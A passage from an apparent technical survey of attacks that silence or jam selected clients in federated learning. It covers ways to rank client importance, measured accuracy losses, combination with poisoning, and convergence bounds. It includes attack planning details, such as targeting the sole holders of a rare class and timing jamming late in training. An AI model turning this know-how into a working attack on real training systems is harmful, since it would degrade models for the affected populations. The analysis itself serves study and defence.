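The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, handles this case. Imagine that the clients join the training one by one, and let v(S) be the quality of the model that a group S would train. The Shapley value of client i is the average of

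v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

over all orders in which the clients could join, where S is the group that joined before i. In the example, each of the two clients arrives before the other in half of the orders and gets the credit then, so each has half the value of the class.

Each group of clients would need its own training run, and 10 clients form 1,024 groups, while 100 clients form about 10³⁰. Practical methods therefore sample some of the groups, or apply the idea within single rounds, where few clients take part.

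In *DROPFL*, Qian and colleagues use Shapley values for an attack. Their partial-knowledge adversary keeps an estimate of the Shapley value of each client it controls and silences the most valuable first. They measured mostly small accuracy losses.

*Ripple Shapley* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates contributions during a single training run. The method was designed for data payment, not attacks, but it directly addresses the problem that an update also affects later rounds. It gives each training example two scores. One, the *drop*, measures the immediate effect, which is the change in loss on a validation example when the client's model takes a step on that training example. The method sums this change over the client's local steps and multiplies the total by the client's share of the data in the round. Under the paper's sign convention, a helpful example scores below zero.

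The *ripple* follows the effect forward. If an example changes the global model after round t₀, its effect on the loss r rounds after t₀ is approximately

∂L/∂w⁽ᵗ⁰⁺ʳ⁾ · Π_{l=1}^{r−1} (I − ηH⁽ᵗ⁰⁺ˡ⁾) · ∂w⁽ᵗ⁰⁺¹⁾/∂z

The rightmost factor is the change that example z made to the model w. Moving left, each bracket carries that change through one more round, where η is the step size and H is the *Hessian*, a matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current model. The leftmost factor converts what remains of the change into a change in loss. In the ten-client example, each bracket equals one half, so the effect of a single missed round faded quickly.

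A full Hessian is too large to handle, so Zeng and colleagues keep only the 20 directions in which the loss curves most. Over 100 rounds, training with their method took about twice as long as plain training, while three earlier Shapley methods took 9 to 128 times as long.

The shortcut's final formula discards any part of a change that lies outside the directions it keeps, which removes the influence that should last longest. Where the loss hardly curves, ηH is close to zero and the bracket is close to one, so a change in such a direction should survive almost intact. How much this distorts the scores depends on how much of the validation gradient also lies outside the kept directions. Zeng and colleagues count the discarding as a fairness property, because an example whose gradient lies wholly outside those directions gets a ripple of zero.

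An adversary using Ripple Shapley also has to wait for its scores. The method measures how far an update's effect spreads through later rounds, so the full score is ready only when the whole window of those rounds has passed. To use the score in an attack, the adversary still has to assume that the client's next updates will behave like its earlier ones.

### Estimating removal without retraining

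The most direct measure of a client's importance is to train again without it and compare the two models. Doing this for each of 100 clients means 100 further training runs. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, propose an estimate called *Fed-Influence* that needs no retraining. For client c, it keeps a running guess εₜ of the difference between the model that would have resulted without c and the actual one:

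εₜ = Mₜεₜ₋₁ + (wₜ without c − wₜ)

The bracket is the immediate effect of leaving c out of round t's average. It is zero if c did not take part in that round, and is otherwise easy to calculate from the individual updates. The term Mₜεₜ₋₁ is the effect of c's absence from all earlier rounds, carried through the other clients' local training. Mₜ is an average of products of factors of the form I − ηH, which Ripple Shapley also uses. Adding εₜ to the current model gives an estimate of the model without c, and one can then measure its loss on any test data, including data from a target population.

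The accuracy of the estimate depends on the shape of the loss. Xue and colleagues prove that with a strongly convex loss and small enough steps, the error stays bounded because each round shrinks the old error. With a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, the error can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which the bound on the error grows exponentially. In a small test network trained with overly large steps, the estimate for one layer reached about 10¹¹ by round 200, too large to be useful. Xue and colleagues therefore check every layer, and if the carried-over term has grown in a layer, they drop it from that layer for the rest of training.

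Unusually, they compared their estimates with actual retraining. The correlation between the estimated and true effects of removal on test loss was 0.99 for logistic regression, 0.80 for the small test network and 0.62 for a larger convolutional network with 100 clients. They also removed the clients with the highest estimated influence three quarters of the way through training or slightly earlier, then continued training. This harmed the final model more than removing randomly chosen clients did. The shadow executions lack this kind of comparison, although the clients here were removed permanently from one point on, without a budget per round.

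The method of Xue and colleagues appears to add far more communication than the slight amount they report. To approximate the Hessian, each participant uploads the gradients of 50 individual examples for every local step. With two to five local steps, a client sends 100 to 250 vectors, each as long as the model, instead of the usual one. A gradient from a single example also reveals more about that example than an update averaged over many, so a server that uses secure aggregation to protect privacy could not collect these gradients.

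Fed-Influence estimates the effect of removing one client at a time, so it would give a near-zero score to each of the two clients that share a rare class. Summing a group's scores can therefore badly underestimate what the adversary gains by silencing the whole group.

### What each attacker can calculate

Most of these estimators suit a server, or a researcher who runs a simulation, much better than an attacker on the network.

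| Estimator | Works with encrypted updates? | What else the adversary needs | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow execution | Yes | Each client's data distribution, and the computing power for full training runs | Before round 1 |
| Current gradient norm | No | Time to compare the updates before any of them arrives | Any round |
| Loss difference | Yes, with more errors | The global model in each round, and data from the target population | After about 30 rounds in the tests |
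| Shapley value in *DROPFL* | No | Control of the clients it ranks | Once those clients have taken part |
| Ripple Shapley | No | Scores and curvature data that clients calculate on their own examples | Some rounds after the update |
| Fed-Influence | No | Gradients of single examples from all participants | Once the client has taken part |

If a system uses encrypted traffic or secure aggregation, its defender can therefore concentrate on attackers who choose targets through loss differences or shadow executions. The server can slow down the use of loss differences by sending the global model only to sampled clients. Shadow executions don't depend on anything the server sends during training, but keeping secret what kind of data each participant holds helps against them. This may be possible for phones but hardly for well-known organisations.

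### Scores that clients can change

All these methods rely on clients behaving honestly, and several would be easy to fool. Ranking by current gradient norm is an extreme case, because a client can move up the ranking by multiplying its update by ten, without having better data. An adversary that ranks clients this way would spend its budget on that client and leave the valuable ones alone. Such a decoy would also harm training, though, because the inflated update distorts the model whenever the server receives it.

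In Ripple Shapley, each client calculates the immediate contribution of its own examples and uploads the result along with its update. The server has no access to the data, so it can't redo the calculation. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the scores to set prices for data, which gives every client a reason to report more than it contributed. Their tests include clients with corrupted data, but a client with good data could also send a false score. Fed-Influence has a similar weakness, since the clients pick the 50 examples whose gradients they upload.

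An adversary that silences clients can distort the server's contribution scores without sending anything false. Ripple Shapley adds up a client's contributions over the rounds in which its data entered the model, so a repeatedly silenced client's score falls behind the others, and the client would be paid less if payment followed the score. A server applying the method of Severi and colleagues would instead take a mean over the rounds in which the client's update arrived. That mean does not change while the client is silenced, so it is the safer record for a server that wants to know which clients it has lost.

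## Choosing whom to silence, and the damage measured

An adversary that has estimated which clients matter still has to choose whom to silence in each round, because the server may have sampled none of the important clients, or more of them than the adversary's budget covers. Researchers have tested several selection rules and measured damage ranging from none to the complete loss of a class. Most of this variation depends on whether other clients can supply what the silenced ones would have sent.

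### Five selection rules

| Rule | What the adversary needs | Clients silenced in a round |
|---|---|---|
| Silence sampled candidates (Su and colleagues) | A list made before training, and knowledge of who has been sampled | As many as the sample contains, up to a cap |
| Silence the largest current updates (Su and colleagues) | All the sampled clients' updates before the server gets them | As many as the budget allows |
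| Silence a fixed list (Severi and colleagues, Qian and colleagues) | A way to cut off the same clients every time | However many the server happens to sample |
| Rotate groups every 100 rounds (Su and colleagues) | Nothing about the clients' data | A quarter, a fifth or a tenth of the sample on average |
| Jam up to a maximum while holding an average (Shi and Sagduyu) | Overheard updates, and a jammer within range | Varies between rounds |

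In the image experiment of Su and colleagues, the adversary goes through the ten sampled clients in random order and silences those on its list of 35 candidates until it reaches the cap. At ε = 0.2, the cap is two clients, and about three quarters of samples contain more candidates than that. At ε = 0.8, the cap is eight and rarely matters. The preprint states that only two clients respond per round in that setting, but this requires at least eight candidates in the sample, which should happen in about six of the 2,000 rounds. Under the rule as described, the adversary silences an average of 1.9 clients per round at ε = 0.2 and 3.5 at ε = 0.8, so quadrupling the cap less than doubles the number of clients silenced.

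An adversary that silences the clients with the largest updates always silences as many as the cap allows. In the Shakespeare experiment, the cap ε is 0.7 and the server samples 20 clients, so 14 go silent and six remain. The cap is lower than in the harsher image experiment, but the share of clients silenced is twice as high.

For the rotating attack, Su and colleagues gave each of 100 clients images from two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that 20 clients held each class. The adversary divided the clients at random into four, five or ten groups and silenced one group at a time. With four groups, about five of the 20 holders of a class were silent at once, and the other 15 could still take part. The experiment didn't include a harsher version, in which an adversary that knew the data could put all 20 holders of the same two classes into one group. This would remove both classes completely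 for 100 rounds at a time, with the same average budget as five random groups.

Su and colleagues used their three rules to compare server algorithms with each other. Their preprint includes no run without an adversary, so measurements of how much accuracy an algorithm loses when the adversary silences clients have to come from other experiments.

### Silencing the clients that hold one class

Severi and colleagues provide the most complete comparison. They trained small convolutional networks for 100 rounds on EMNIST and 200 on the other two datasets, sampling ten clients per round. In each case, 15 clients held the target class. An adversary with perfect knowledge silenced 5, 10 or all 15 of them from the first round. An adversary that saw only encrypted traffic watched for 30 rounds and then silenced the clients at the top of its list. A third adversary silenced clients at random as a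 baseline. The table shows the final accuracy on the target class, averaged over four trials.

| Dataset and accuracy without attack | Clients silenced | Perfect knowledge | Encrypted traffic | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 80% | 5 | 66% | 78% | 82% |
| | 10 | 40% | 76% | 81% |
| | 15 | 0% | 71% | 82% |
| FashionMNIST, 55% | 5 | 32% | 38% | 53% |
| | 10 | 9% | 13% | 53% |
| | 15 | 0% | 1% | 50% |
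| DBPedia, 53% | 5 | 6% | 6% | 54% |
| | 10 | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| | 15 | 0% | 0% | 45% |

On EMNIST, silencing 15 well-chosen clients cuts accuracy on the target class from 80% to 0%, while silencing 15 random clients has no effect. A random set of 15 out of 100 clients includes only 2.25 holders of the target class on average, so about 13 holders remain to train the model on it. In the two smaller federations, a random set of 15 includes 3.75 holders on average, and the random attack does slightly more harm.

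The same count explains much of the encrypted column. On EMNIST, the adversary's list of 15 contained between five and seven real holders, and accuracy was 71%, close to the 66% after silencing five known holders. On DBPedia, its list was accurate enough that silencing five clients from it reduced accuracy from 53% to 6%, as low as with perfect knowledge.

The attack is weaker but still works when the adversary sees only part of the network. On FashionMNIST, an adversary that could observe 20 of the 60 clients and silence ten cut the target accuracy by a relative 44%. An accuracy of 55% would fall to about 31%.

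Overall accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average when the adversary could read the updates, and by one point when it couldn't. The loss was almost entirely in the target class. In a longer test on DBPedia, an adversary that read the updates and silenced five clients reduced accuracy on a different class from 87% to 17%. Overall accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, which is what a 70-point loss in one of 14 classes would cause by itself.

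The choice of class matters as much as the choice of clients. When the adversary silenced five of the 15 holders in a 300-round test on FashionMNIST, accuracy on T-shirts fell from 47% to 36%, but accuracy on trousers fell only from 95% to 93%. Trousers look like nothing else in the dataset, so the ten remaining holders are probably enough for the model to learn to recognise them. With five clients silenced, the losses in the table were largest on FashionMNIST and DBPedia, where the model recognised only about half of the target class even without an attack. Differences of a few points mean little because the results are noisy. Without any attack, accuracy on T-shirts was 55% after 200 rounds in one set of trials and 47% after 300 rounds in another.

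### Lost accuracy and lost time

Some of the damage is delay. On EMNIST without an attack, accuracy on the target class was 65% after 50 rounds and 80% after 100. With five holders silenced from the start, it was 48% after 50 rounds and 66% after 100, so the attacked model needed about twice as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. Training for longer might recover much of this loss. On DBPedia, more training would hardly have helped. With five holders silenced, accuracy rose from 3% after 100 rounds to 6% after 200, while without an attack it rose from 36% to 53%.

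In tests on handwritten digits, Qian and colleagues also found that both random and Shapley-guided silencing increased the number of rounds the model needed to reach 90% accuracy.

An adversary that stops early gives the model a chance to recover. Stricker and colleagues let the organisation with the most data take part in only two of 20 rounds, and varied when those rounds came. The model improved while the organisation was present and lost the gain within a few rounds after it left. Taking part in the last two rounds therefore helped the final model more than taking part in the first two. This suggests that an adversary with limited energy would do best to save it for the end of training.

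*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern for clients that train on false labels. When the poisoning stopped after 75 of 200 rounds, the model usually recovered quickly. Poisoning that began at round 75 could affect the final model, especially if a malicious client took part in the last round.

### Smaller losses in overall accuracy

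Qian and colleagues report much milder damage. In one setting with strongly skewed data, their Shapley-guided adversary lowered overall accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. In tests on q-FedAvg, a variant of FedAvg that gives more weight to clients on whose data the model does badly, Shapley-guided silencing reduced accuracy by 3.17% more than random silencing of the same clients.

The 3.3-point loss is in overall accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the fall from 80% to 0%. Severi and colleagues also found losses of one to four points in overall accuracy. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, a fall of 3.3 points could mean that every class got slightly worse, or that one class lost 33 points and the others nothing. Qian and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their result doesn't show which happened. The loss may also have been small because their adversary had a limited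 choice of clients.

### The same clients every time, or different ones

Shi and Sagduyu trained a network with only 14,626 parameters to distinguish two kinds of radio signal. Ten radio sensors in different places acted as clients and took part in all 100 rounds. Without an attack, the model was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Shi and Sagduyu first silenced one sensor at a time, each for an entire training run. The worst choice reduced accuracy to 84.8%, while silencing another sensor made no difference. The two most harmful choices were the sensors whose own models were least accurate. Shi and Sagduyu reason that such a client probably holds unusual data that the others can't replace. Low accuracy isn't a reliable guide, though, since the sensor that made no difference had the third-worst model.

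A practical adversary has to choose its targets early. Shi and Sagduyu's adversary overheard the clients' models for three rounds and then jammed those that differed most from the global model. With one client jammed, accuracy was 91.4%, the same as the average over the ten single-sensor tests, so the adversary did no better than a random choice. With two clients jammed, accuracy fell to 87.3%.

Spreading the budget unevenly over the rounds mostly weakened the attack. The next table compares a jammer that always silences the same clients with one that can vary how many it silences per round while keeping the same average.

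| Average silenced per round | Most silenced in any round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 91.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 90.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 87.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 94.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 93.6% |

At an average of two, the flexible jammer did almost no damage. Shi and Sagduyu explain that a client can still pass on what its data contain if it gets through in some rounds. At an average of one, flexibility helped slightly, but the difference of 1.1 points may be chance, since they don't report the spread between repeated runs.

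Choosing new targets every round didn't help the adversary either. With two clients jammed, accuracy was 92.0% when the adversary ranked the clients again each round and 87.3% when it kept its original targets. After the first few rounds, the models it overhears already reflect its own attack, which makes the new rankings unreliable.

Flexibility is more useful to a jammer when some clients are slow. In another test, six of the ten sensors sent an update only every second round, so a jammer could silence each of them using half as much of its budget. With a budget of four, a jammer that took this into account reduced accuracy to 72.3%, while simpler jammers left it as high as 93.4%.

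This paper's most striking figure, an accuracy of 63.1% after an attack on a single client, comes from jamming the downlink, so it doesn't measure the effect of silence. The introduction also assigns this figure to the flexible jammer, although the results show that it belongs to the fixed one.

### Training with ordinary dropouts

According to several studies, federated learning tolerates missing clients well. In *Resilient Federated Learning on Embedded Devices with Constrained Network Connectivity*, Li, Liu and colleagues trained a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and a much smaller one on handwritten digits. They used ten clients, some with too little bandwidth to upload their updates, and repeated each experiment ten times. When 10% to 20% of clients were affected, the loss of accuracy was negligible in most cases. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data, the model did slightly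 better than with all clients present.

This doesn't contradict the jamming results, although both federations had ten clients. In Shi and Sagduyu's single-sensor tests, silencing any one of six sensors lowered accuracy by less than 1.6 percentage points, and only two of the ten sensors lowered it by more than five. Someone who removed one sensor at random would probably conclude that the system tolerates dropouts, but an adversary needs to silence only one of those two. Li and colleagues chose their unreliable clients without regard to their data and plotted only overall accuracy, so their tests show little about what would happen if an adversary silenced the only clients that hold a rare class.

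*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* gives a medical example in which the model may work badly for patients from minority populations if the clients representing them drop out. The survey also notes that an attacker may own these clients and withdraw them at a critical stage, which requires no interference with the network.

### Why the losses differ so widely

The federations of Stricker and colleagues show how other participants can replace missing data. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 among ten organisations, and in some experiments only the first four took part. The largest of those four held 81% of the group's deer pictures and 82% of its frog pictures. When all ten took part, it still held 55% of the deer pictures but only 19% of the frog pictures, because other organisations had many frog pictures. Losing this organisation would therefore threaten both classes in the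 small federation but mainly deer in the large one.

Adding participants helps only if they bring similar data. Stricker and colleagues compared how well the model worked for the missing organisation and for the others. On CIFAR-100, the gap was negligible with four organisations and largest with eight, because the added organisations made the data more uneven. The gap shrank with ten, when the whole dataset was in use.

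The number of clients holding a class doesn't fully explain the damage. In a round without any of these clients, the model learns nothing about the class and may forget some of what it had learned. The following table gives the share of such rounds in the perfect-knowledge attacks of Severi and colleagues, calculated from the numbers of clients.

| Dataset | Holders silenced | Rounds without a holder | Target accuracy |
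|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 0 of 15 | 18% | 80% |
| EMNIST | 5 of 15 | 33% | 66% |
| EMNIST | 10 of 15 | 58% | 40% |
| DBPedia | 0 of 15 | 4% | 53% |
| DBPedia | 5 of 15 | 14% | 6% |

The digit model still reached 40% when more than half of the rounds contributed nothing to the target class, but the text model failed when only one round in seven contributed nothing. The text model had ten holders left, and the average round included 1.7 of them. Clients without the class probably train the model never to predict it, and on DBPedia too few holders remained to outweigh them. If so, the damage can rise suddenly once the number of holders falls below some level, which depends on the task. An assessor can't calculate this level from the client list and has to measure it by silencing more and more holders.

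### Adding false updates

An adversary may also control some clients that send false updates. Severi and colleagues combined this poisoning with silencing on EMNIST. Their malicious clients relabelled examples of the target class as another class, trained on the result and multiplied their updates by ten. If the server accepted updates of any length, poisoning did more damage than silencing clients, even when the silencing adversary had perfect knowledge, so an adversary who could poison had little need to silence clients as well.

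Silence matters more once the server limits what a false update can do. A common defence is *clipping*, which shortens every update that exceeds a set length. With clipping, and an adversary that could read the updates, the accuracy on the target class was:

| Attack | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 7 clients silenced | 59% |
| 7 clients poisoned | 66% |
| 7 silenced and 7 poisoned | 40% |

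The separate losses are 21 and 14 points, and the combined loss is 40, slightly more than their sum. Clipping does not counter silence, because a missing update has no length to limit. Silence was also the stronger attack in training runs of only 50 rounds, because it keeps the model from seeing the first examples of the class. On DBPedia, when the adversary could read the updates, five silenced and five poisoned clients reduced accuracy on all three tested classes to zero, with or without clipping.

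Silence also helps an adversary by making its own clients a larger part of each round. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give the malicious share of responders as

f·p_B / (f·p_B + (N − f)·p_H)

Here N is the number of clients, f is the number of malicious clients, and p_B and p_H are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client take part. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all 20 respond. If all 80 honest clients respond too, the malicious share is 20%. If the adversary halves honest participation, 40 honest clients remain, and the malicious share rises to 20/60, or one third.

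With equal datasets, the formula can be written in terms of the silence budget. If the adversary uses the whole budget on honest clients and everyone else responds, a malicious share q becomes

q / (1 − ε)

A defence that tolerates any malicious share below 25% can fail when only 20% of clients are malicious, because silencing honest clients at ε = 0.2 raises the malicious share of responders to 25%. At ε = 0.6, half of the responders are malicious, and even a median can fail. The adversary doesn't need to estimate any client's influence to raise the share, because silencing any honest client has the same effect on it.

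Small rounds make the problem worse because their composition varies more. In a large federation with 20% malicious clients, a round with ten responders has a 3% chance of being at least half malicious. If silencing honest clients has raised the malicious share to one third, the chance is 21%.

Some defences also need a minimum number of responders. *Krum* selects the update that most resembles the others, and its guarantee typically requires at least 2f + 3 responders if f of them are malicious. With 20 malicious responders the minimum is 43, so the guarantee no longer holds if fewer than 23 honest clients respond.

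Maric and Abbas stress that a broken guarantee doesn't mean that the model fails, and they trained no models to measure how often it would. Earlier experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues give some indication. They used 50 clients with similar data, five of which took part in each round. When at least 10% of the clients were malicious and the server was more likely to pick them than honest ones, the model's recall on the attacked class (the share of that class's examples it recognises) fell by more than 20 percentage points. With 10% malicious clients and ordinary sampling, the drop at the end of training was between 2 and 10 points. The adversary made its own clients more available instead of silencing honest ones, but either method changes the mix of updates the server receives.

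## How much a limited adversary can shift the result of training

Experiments cannot rule out a worse attack, because the damage they measure depends heavily on the dataset and on which clients go silent. Su and colleagues prove that the squared error remaining after long training is at most proportional to the adversary's silence budget ε, whichever clients it silences within that budget. The proof needs basic calculus and one classical inequality, and it shows where the bound is sharp and where it is too weak to be useful.

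### Measuring how much clients differ

Since the adversary relies on differences between clients, any limit on the damage has to depend on how large those differences are. Su and colleagues use the *(B, G) condition*, which requires that for every model θ

Σᵢ wᵢ‖∇Fᵢ(θ)‖² ≤ B²‖∇F(θ)‖² + G²

where ∇ denotes the gradient, ‖·‖ is length, B is at least 1 and G is at least 0. The left side is the weighted mean of the clients' squared gradient lengths. At a stationary point of F, the global gradient is zero and only G² remains on the right, so G limits how hard the clients still pull against each other there. B allows the disagreement to grow as the global gradient gets longer. If all clients draw on the same data distribution, B = 1 and G = 0.

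In the ten-client example, eight clients have the gradient θ and two have θ − 10. The mean square of these gradients is (θ − 2)² + 16. Since the global gradient is θ − 2, the condition holds with B = 1 and G = 4.

Many analyses, including that of Wang and Ji, omit B and cap the spread of the clients' gradients around the global gradient at G², which is equivalent to setting B = 1. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that this version fails even for simple regression problems. Suppose that one client has the error ½θ² and another has ½(2θ)². The gap between their gradients, θ and 4θ, grows without limit as θ grows, so no finite G is enough. With B ≈ 1.17, the condition holds even for G = 0.

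The other quantity is the gradient noise σ. Client i computes its gradient on a batch of nᵢ examples, and σᵢ² is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between this batch gradient and the true gradient ∇Fᵢ. The weighted mean of the σᵢ² is σ². Doubling every batch size halves σ² if the examples are independent.

### A server that does not rescale

FedAvg divides the sum of the updates by the total weight of the clients that respond. Su and colleagues analyse a variant that replaces this division with a constant:

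θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + β Σ wᵢ(θᵢ − θₜ)

The sum runs over the responding clients, θᵢ is client i's model after local training, and β is the *amplification factor*, which stays the same however many clients respond. A natural choice is β = M/K, which compensates for the clients the server did not sample. The server doesn't need the value of ε.

Suppose that 100 clients have equal data and the server samples ten of them, so each wᵢ is 0.01 and β is 10. If all ten respond, each has a weight of 0.1 in the new model. If the adversary stops eight from responding, FedAvg raises the weight of each remaining client to 0.5. Under the fixed-β rule, each keeps its weight of 0.1, and the new model is 80% the old model and 20% the average of the two replies. This step is a fifth as large as FedAvg's would be with the same replies.

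If no client responds, FedAvg's average is undefined, while the fixed-β rule leaves the model unchanged. If the server happens to sample mostly clients with large datasets, their weights times β can add up to more than 1, and the fixed-β rule then moves the model past the average of the replies.

The rule doesn't recover the silenced clients' missing updates. In the ten-client example, the eight replies still move the model towards 0 every round, and it still ends there. A fixed β limits how far the model moves in a bad round, which helps when bad rounds alternate with better ones. It also simplifies the proof, because the server's sum is now the sum of all sampled clients' updates minus the sum of the silenced clients' updates.

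### Splitting one round into its parts

Let gᵢ be the gradient that client i computes on its batch at the start of the round. The client takes s local steps of size η. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, the client would move by −sηgᵢ. It changes as the client moves, and the resulting discrepancy, dᵢ, is the *local drift*. The change in the global model is then

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = −βsη Σ_sampled wᵢgᵢ + βsη Σ_silenced wᵢgᵢ + β Σ_responding wᵢdᵢ

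The sum over the sampled clients is the intended step. The server samples clients at random, each with probability p = K/M, and the batch gradients are correct on average, so the expected value of this sum is −βpsη∇F(θₜ), which points in the right direction. The sum over the silenced clients is the selection bias, and the last sum is the total drift.

Drift is the easier of the two errors to control. Su and colleagues assume that the gradients are *L-smooth*, meaning that moving the model by some distance changes a gradient by at most L times that distance. After τ local steps, a client has moved about τη‖gᵢ‖, so its gradient has changed by at most about Lτη‖gᵢ‖. Adding this up over the s steps gives

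‖dᵢ‖ ≤ κ · η²L · s(s − 1)/2 · ‖gᵢ‖

where κ corrects for the fact that the gradient may get longer along the way. If sηL is at most 0.1, κ is at most 1.04 and the drift is about 5% of the intended movement or less. The drift is proportional to η² and the intended step only to η, so the drift becomes negligible as the steps shrink. With a single local step there is none.

The proof for FedProx is almost the same. Its penalty λ on moving away from the global model corresponds to 1/η. When λ is large, a client makes roughly one gradient step of size 1/λ, so s is set to 1 in the analysis. The proof also requires that each client's loss never curves downwards too steeply, which guarantees that the penalised problem has exactly one solution.

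Selection bias doesn't fade in this way. It is multiplied by the same η as the intended step, so smaller steps reduce both equally.

### Why silencing 1% can shift the update by 10%

The central lemma limits the selection bias:

E‖Σ_silenced wᵢgᵢ‖ ≤ p√ε (B‖∇F(θₜ)‖ + G + σ)

where E is the average over the server's sampling and the clients' batches. By the *Cauchy–Schwarz inequality*, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. If each term wᵢgᵢ is written as √wᵢ times √wᵢgᵢ, this gives

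‖Σ_silenced wᵢgᵢ‖² ≤ (Σ_silenced wᵢ) · (Σ_silenced wᵢ‖gᵢ‖²)

If each client's weight is its share nᵢ/N of the data, the silenced weights sum to at most pε, because the budget allows the adversary to silence at most εKN/M examples.

The sum of squared gradients looks harder, since the adversary chooses the clients after seeing their batches. But every term is positive, so the sum can only grow if it includes all the sampled clients. The adversary has no influence on this larger sum, because the server samples first. Its expected value is at most

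p(Σᵢ wᵢ‖∇Fᵢ(θₜ)‖² + σ²) ≤ p(B²‖∇F(θₜ)‖² + G² + σ²)

by the definition of the noise and the (B, G) condition. Multiplying the two limits and taking the square root proves the lemma.

The square root arises because the adversary can silence clients with unusually long gradients. Suppose that a fraction ε of clients have gradients of length a in the same direction and the rest have none. The mean square is εa². If it may not exceed G², a can be as large as G/√ε, and silencing these clients then changes the average by εa = √ε·G. For ε = 1%, this is 10% of G. If all clients had gradients of length G, removing 1% of them would take away at most 1% of G.

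The adversary's budget no longer limits the silenced clients' combined weight to pε if the server weights clients equally when their datasets differ in size. In an earlier example, the server sampled ten of 100 clients, and with ε = 0.2 the adversary could silence ten clients that each drew 20 of the 10,000 examples. Weighted by data, those ten have a combined weight of 0.02, which is exactly pε. With equal weights, they have a combined weight of 0.1, five times the lemma's limit. To keep the guarantee with equal weights, the server has to count the budget in clients instead of examples.

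### From one round to a whole run

Smoothness also limits how much F can change in a round:

F(θₜ₊₁) ≤ F(θₜ) + ∇F(θₜ)·(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ) + (L/2)‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖²

Write x for the length of the global gradient and h for βpsη, the effective step size. For small steps, the drift and the last term matter little, since both are proportional to η². The intended step lowers F by hx² on average. Selection bias can undo at most x times its own length, so the expected decrease is at least

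h[(1 − √ε·B)x² − √ε(G + σ)x]

This is positive as long as

x > √ε(G + σ) / (1 − √ε·B)

As long as the norm of the global gradient exceeds this threshold, F falls on average, whatever the adversary does. F can't fall below its minimum, so the norm can't stay above the threshold forever. If √ε·B is 0.1, the squared threshold is about 1.23ε(G + σ)².

Su and colleagues prove an error floor of

4ε(G + σ)²

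on the expected squared gradient for both FedAvg and FedProx. Their constant is larger than 1.23 because the proof keeps the terms ignored above. For FedProx with the largest steps allowed, these terms reduce the coefficient of x² from 0.9 to about 0.73, and separating drift from selection bias costs a factor of 2. Since 2/0.73² is about 3.75, a constant of 4 is enough. B affects the speed of training and the largest ε allowed, but doesn't appear in the floor.

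The error above the floor shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. With a constant step size η, one part of this excess error is proportional to 1/(ηT), because small steps take longer to reduce the initial loss, and another is proportional to η, because large steps amplify noise and drift. Choosing η proportional to 1/√T makes both parts shrink like 1/√T. If the number of rounds isn't known in advance, the server can instead reduce the step size in proportion to 1/√t, which increases the excess error by a factor of log T. Sampling few clients also slows convergence, because the part of the error that shrinks slowest depends on pT, where p is the fraction of clients sampled each round. For that part, 2,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients are equivalent to 200 rounds with all of them.

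The guarantee covers an average over the rounds, or equivalently a model from a randomly chosen round that the adversary doesn't know in advance. It doesn't cover the last model, which is the one most people would deploy. An adversary that waits until the last rounds to act could leave the average almost unchanged and still damage the final model. Operators could in principle guard against this easily by picking a random round after training, but few would want to use a model from halfway through.

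The limit applies to the expected squared gradient, so a single run can exceed it. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the squared gradient exceeds ten times this limit is at most 10%, but the limit alone gives no stronger guarantee for a single run.

### A stronger result for bowl-shaped objectives

If F is μ-strongly convex, the proof can follow the distance d between the model and the optimum θ* directly. Strong convexity means that the intended step pulls the model towards θ* with a strength of at least μd², in the same units as before. Smoothness means that the global gradient is no longer than Ld. The selection bias can therefore push back with at most d√ε(BLd + G + σ), and the model gets closer on average as long as

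(μ − √ε·BL)d > √ε(G + σ)

Su and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance falls to at most

4ε(G + σ)²/μ²

at a rate of 1/T, with step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/t. This guarantee applies to the last model. Only the global objective has to be strongly convex, so individual clients may have objectives with several valleys.

Dividing by μ² makes the limit much larger when μ is small. The objective is then nearly flat around its minimum, so a slight change in the gradient can move the minimum a long way.

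### Four hundred clients, one of them silent

Suppose 400 clients have equal amounts of data, and each has the objective ½(θ − a)², where a is 0 for 399 of them and 20 for the other. The server samples every client in every round, and the gradients have no noise. The optimum is the average of the a values, 20/400 = 0.05.

If the adversary silences the unusual client in every round, the model converges to 0. The squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025.

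For the limit, ε is 1/400 = 0.0025, μ and L are both 1, and B is 1. G² is the variance of the a values, which is 400/400 − 0.0025 = 0.9975. The floor is

4 × 0.0025 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.01

so the adversary achieves a quarter of what the theorem allows. The simplified threshold gives 0.0028, which is very close to the actual error. In this example, the slack therefore comes almost entirely from the constant 4, and the dependence on ε and G is about right. Su and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no better server algorithm can remove the floor in general.

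The result overestimates the error when the adversary chooses badly. In the example, if the adversary uses the same budget to silence one of the 399 typical clients instead, the model converges to 20/399, and the error drops from 0.05 to about 0.000125, a factor of 399.

The silenced client has only 1/400 of the weight, so its own loss is already about 199 at the true optimum. The attack raises it to 200.

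### Noise that does not average out

In ordinary training, gradient noise cancels as the server takes smaller steps. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (2020) analyses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the basic method of training on random batches, when the gradients also have a systematic error. The resulting error floor is of the order

ζ² + γLσ²

where ζ² limits the squared bias and γ is the step size. Smaller steps reduce the part due to noise but leave the bias. Numerical tests on a strongly convex function of ten variables gave the same picture: the larger of the two terms determined how close training came to the optimum.

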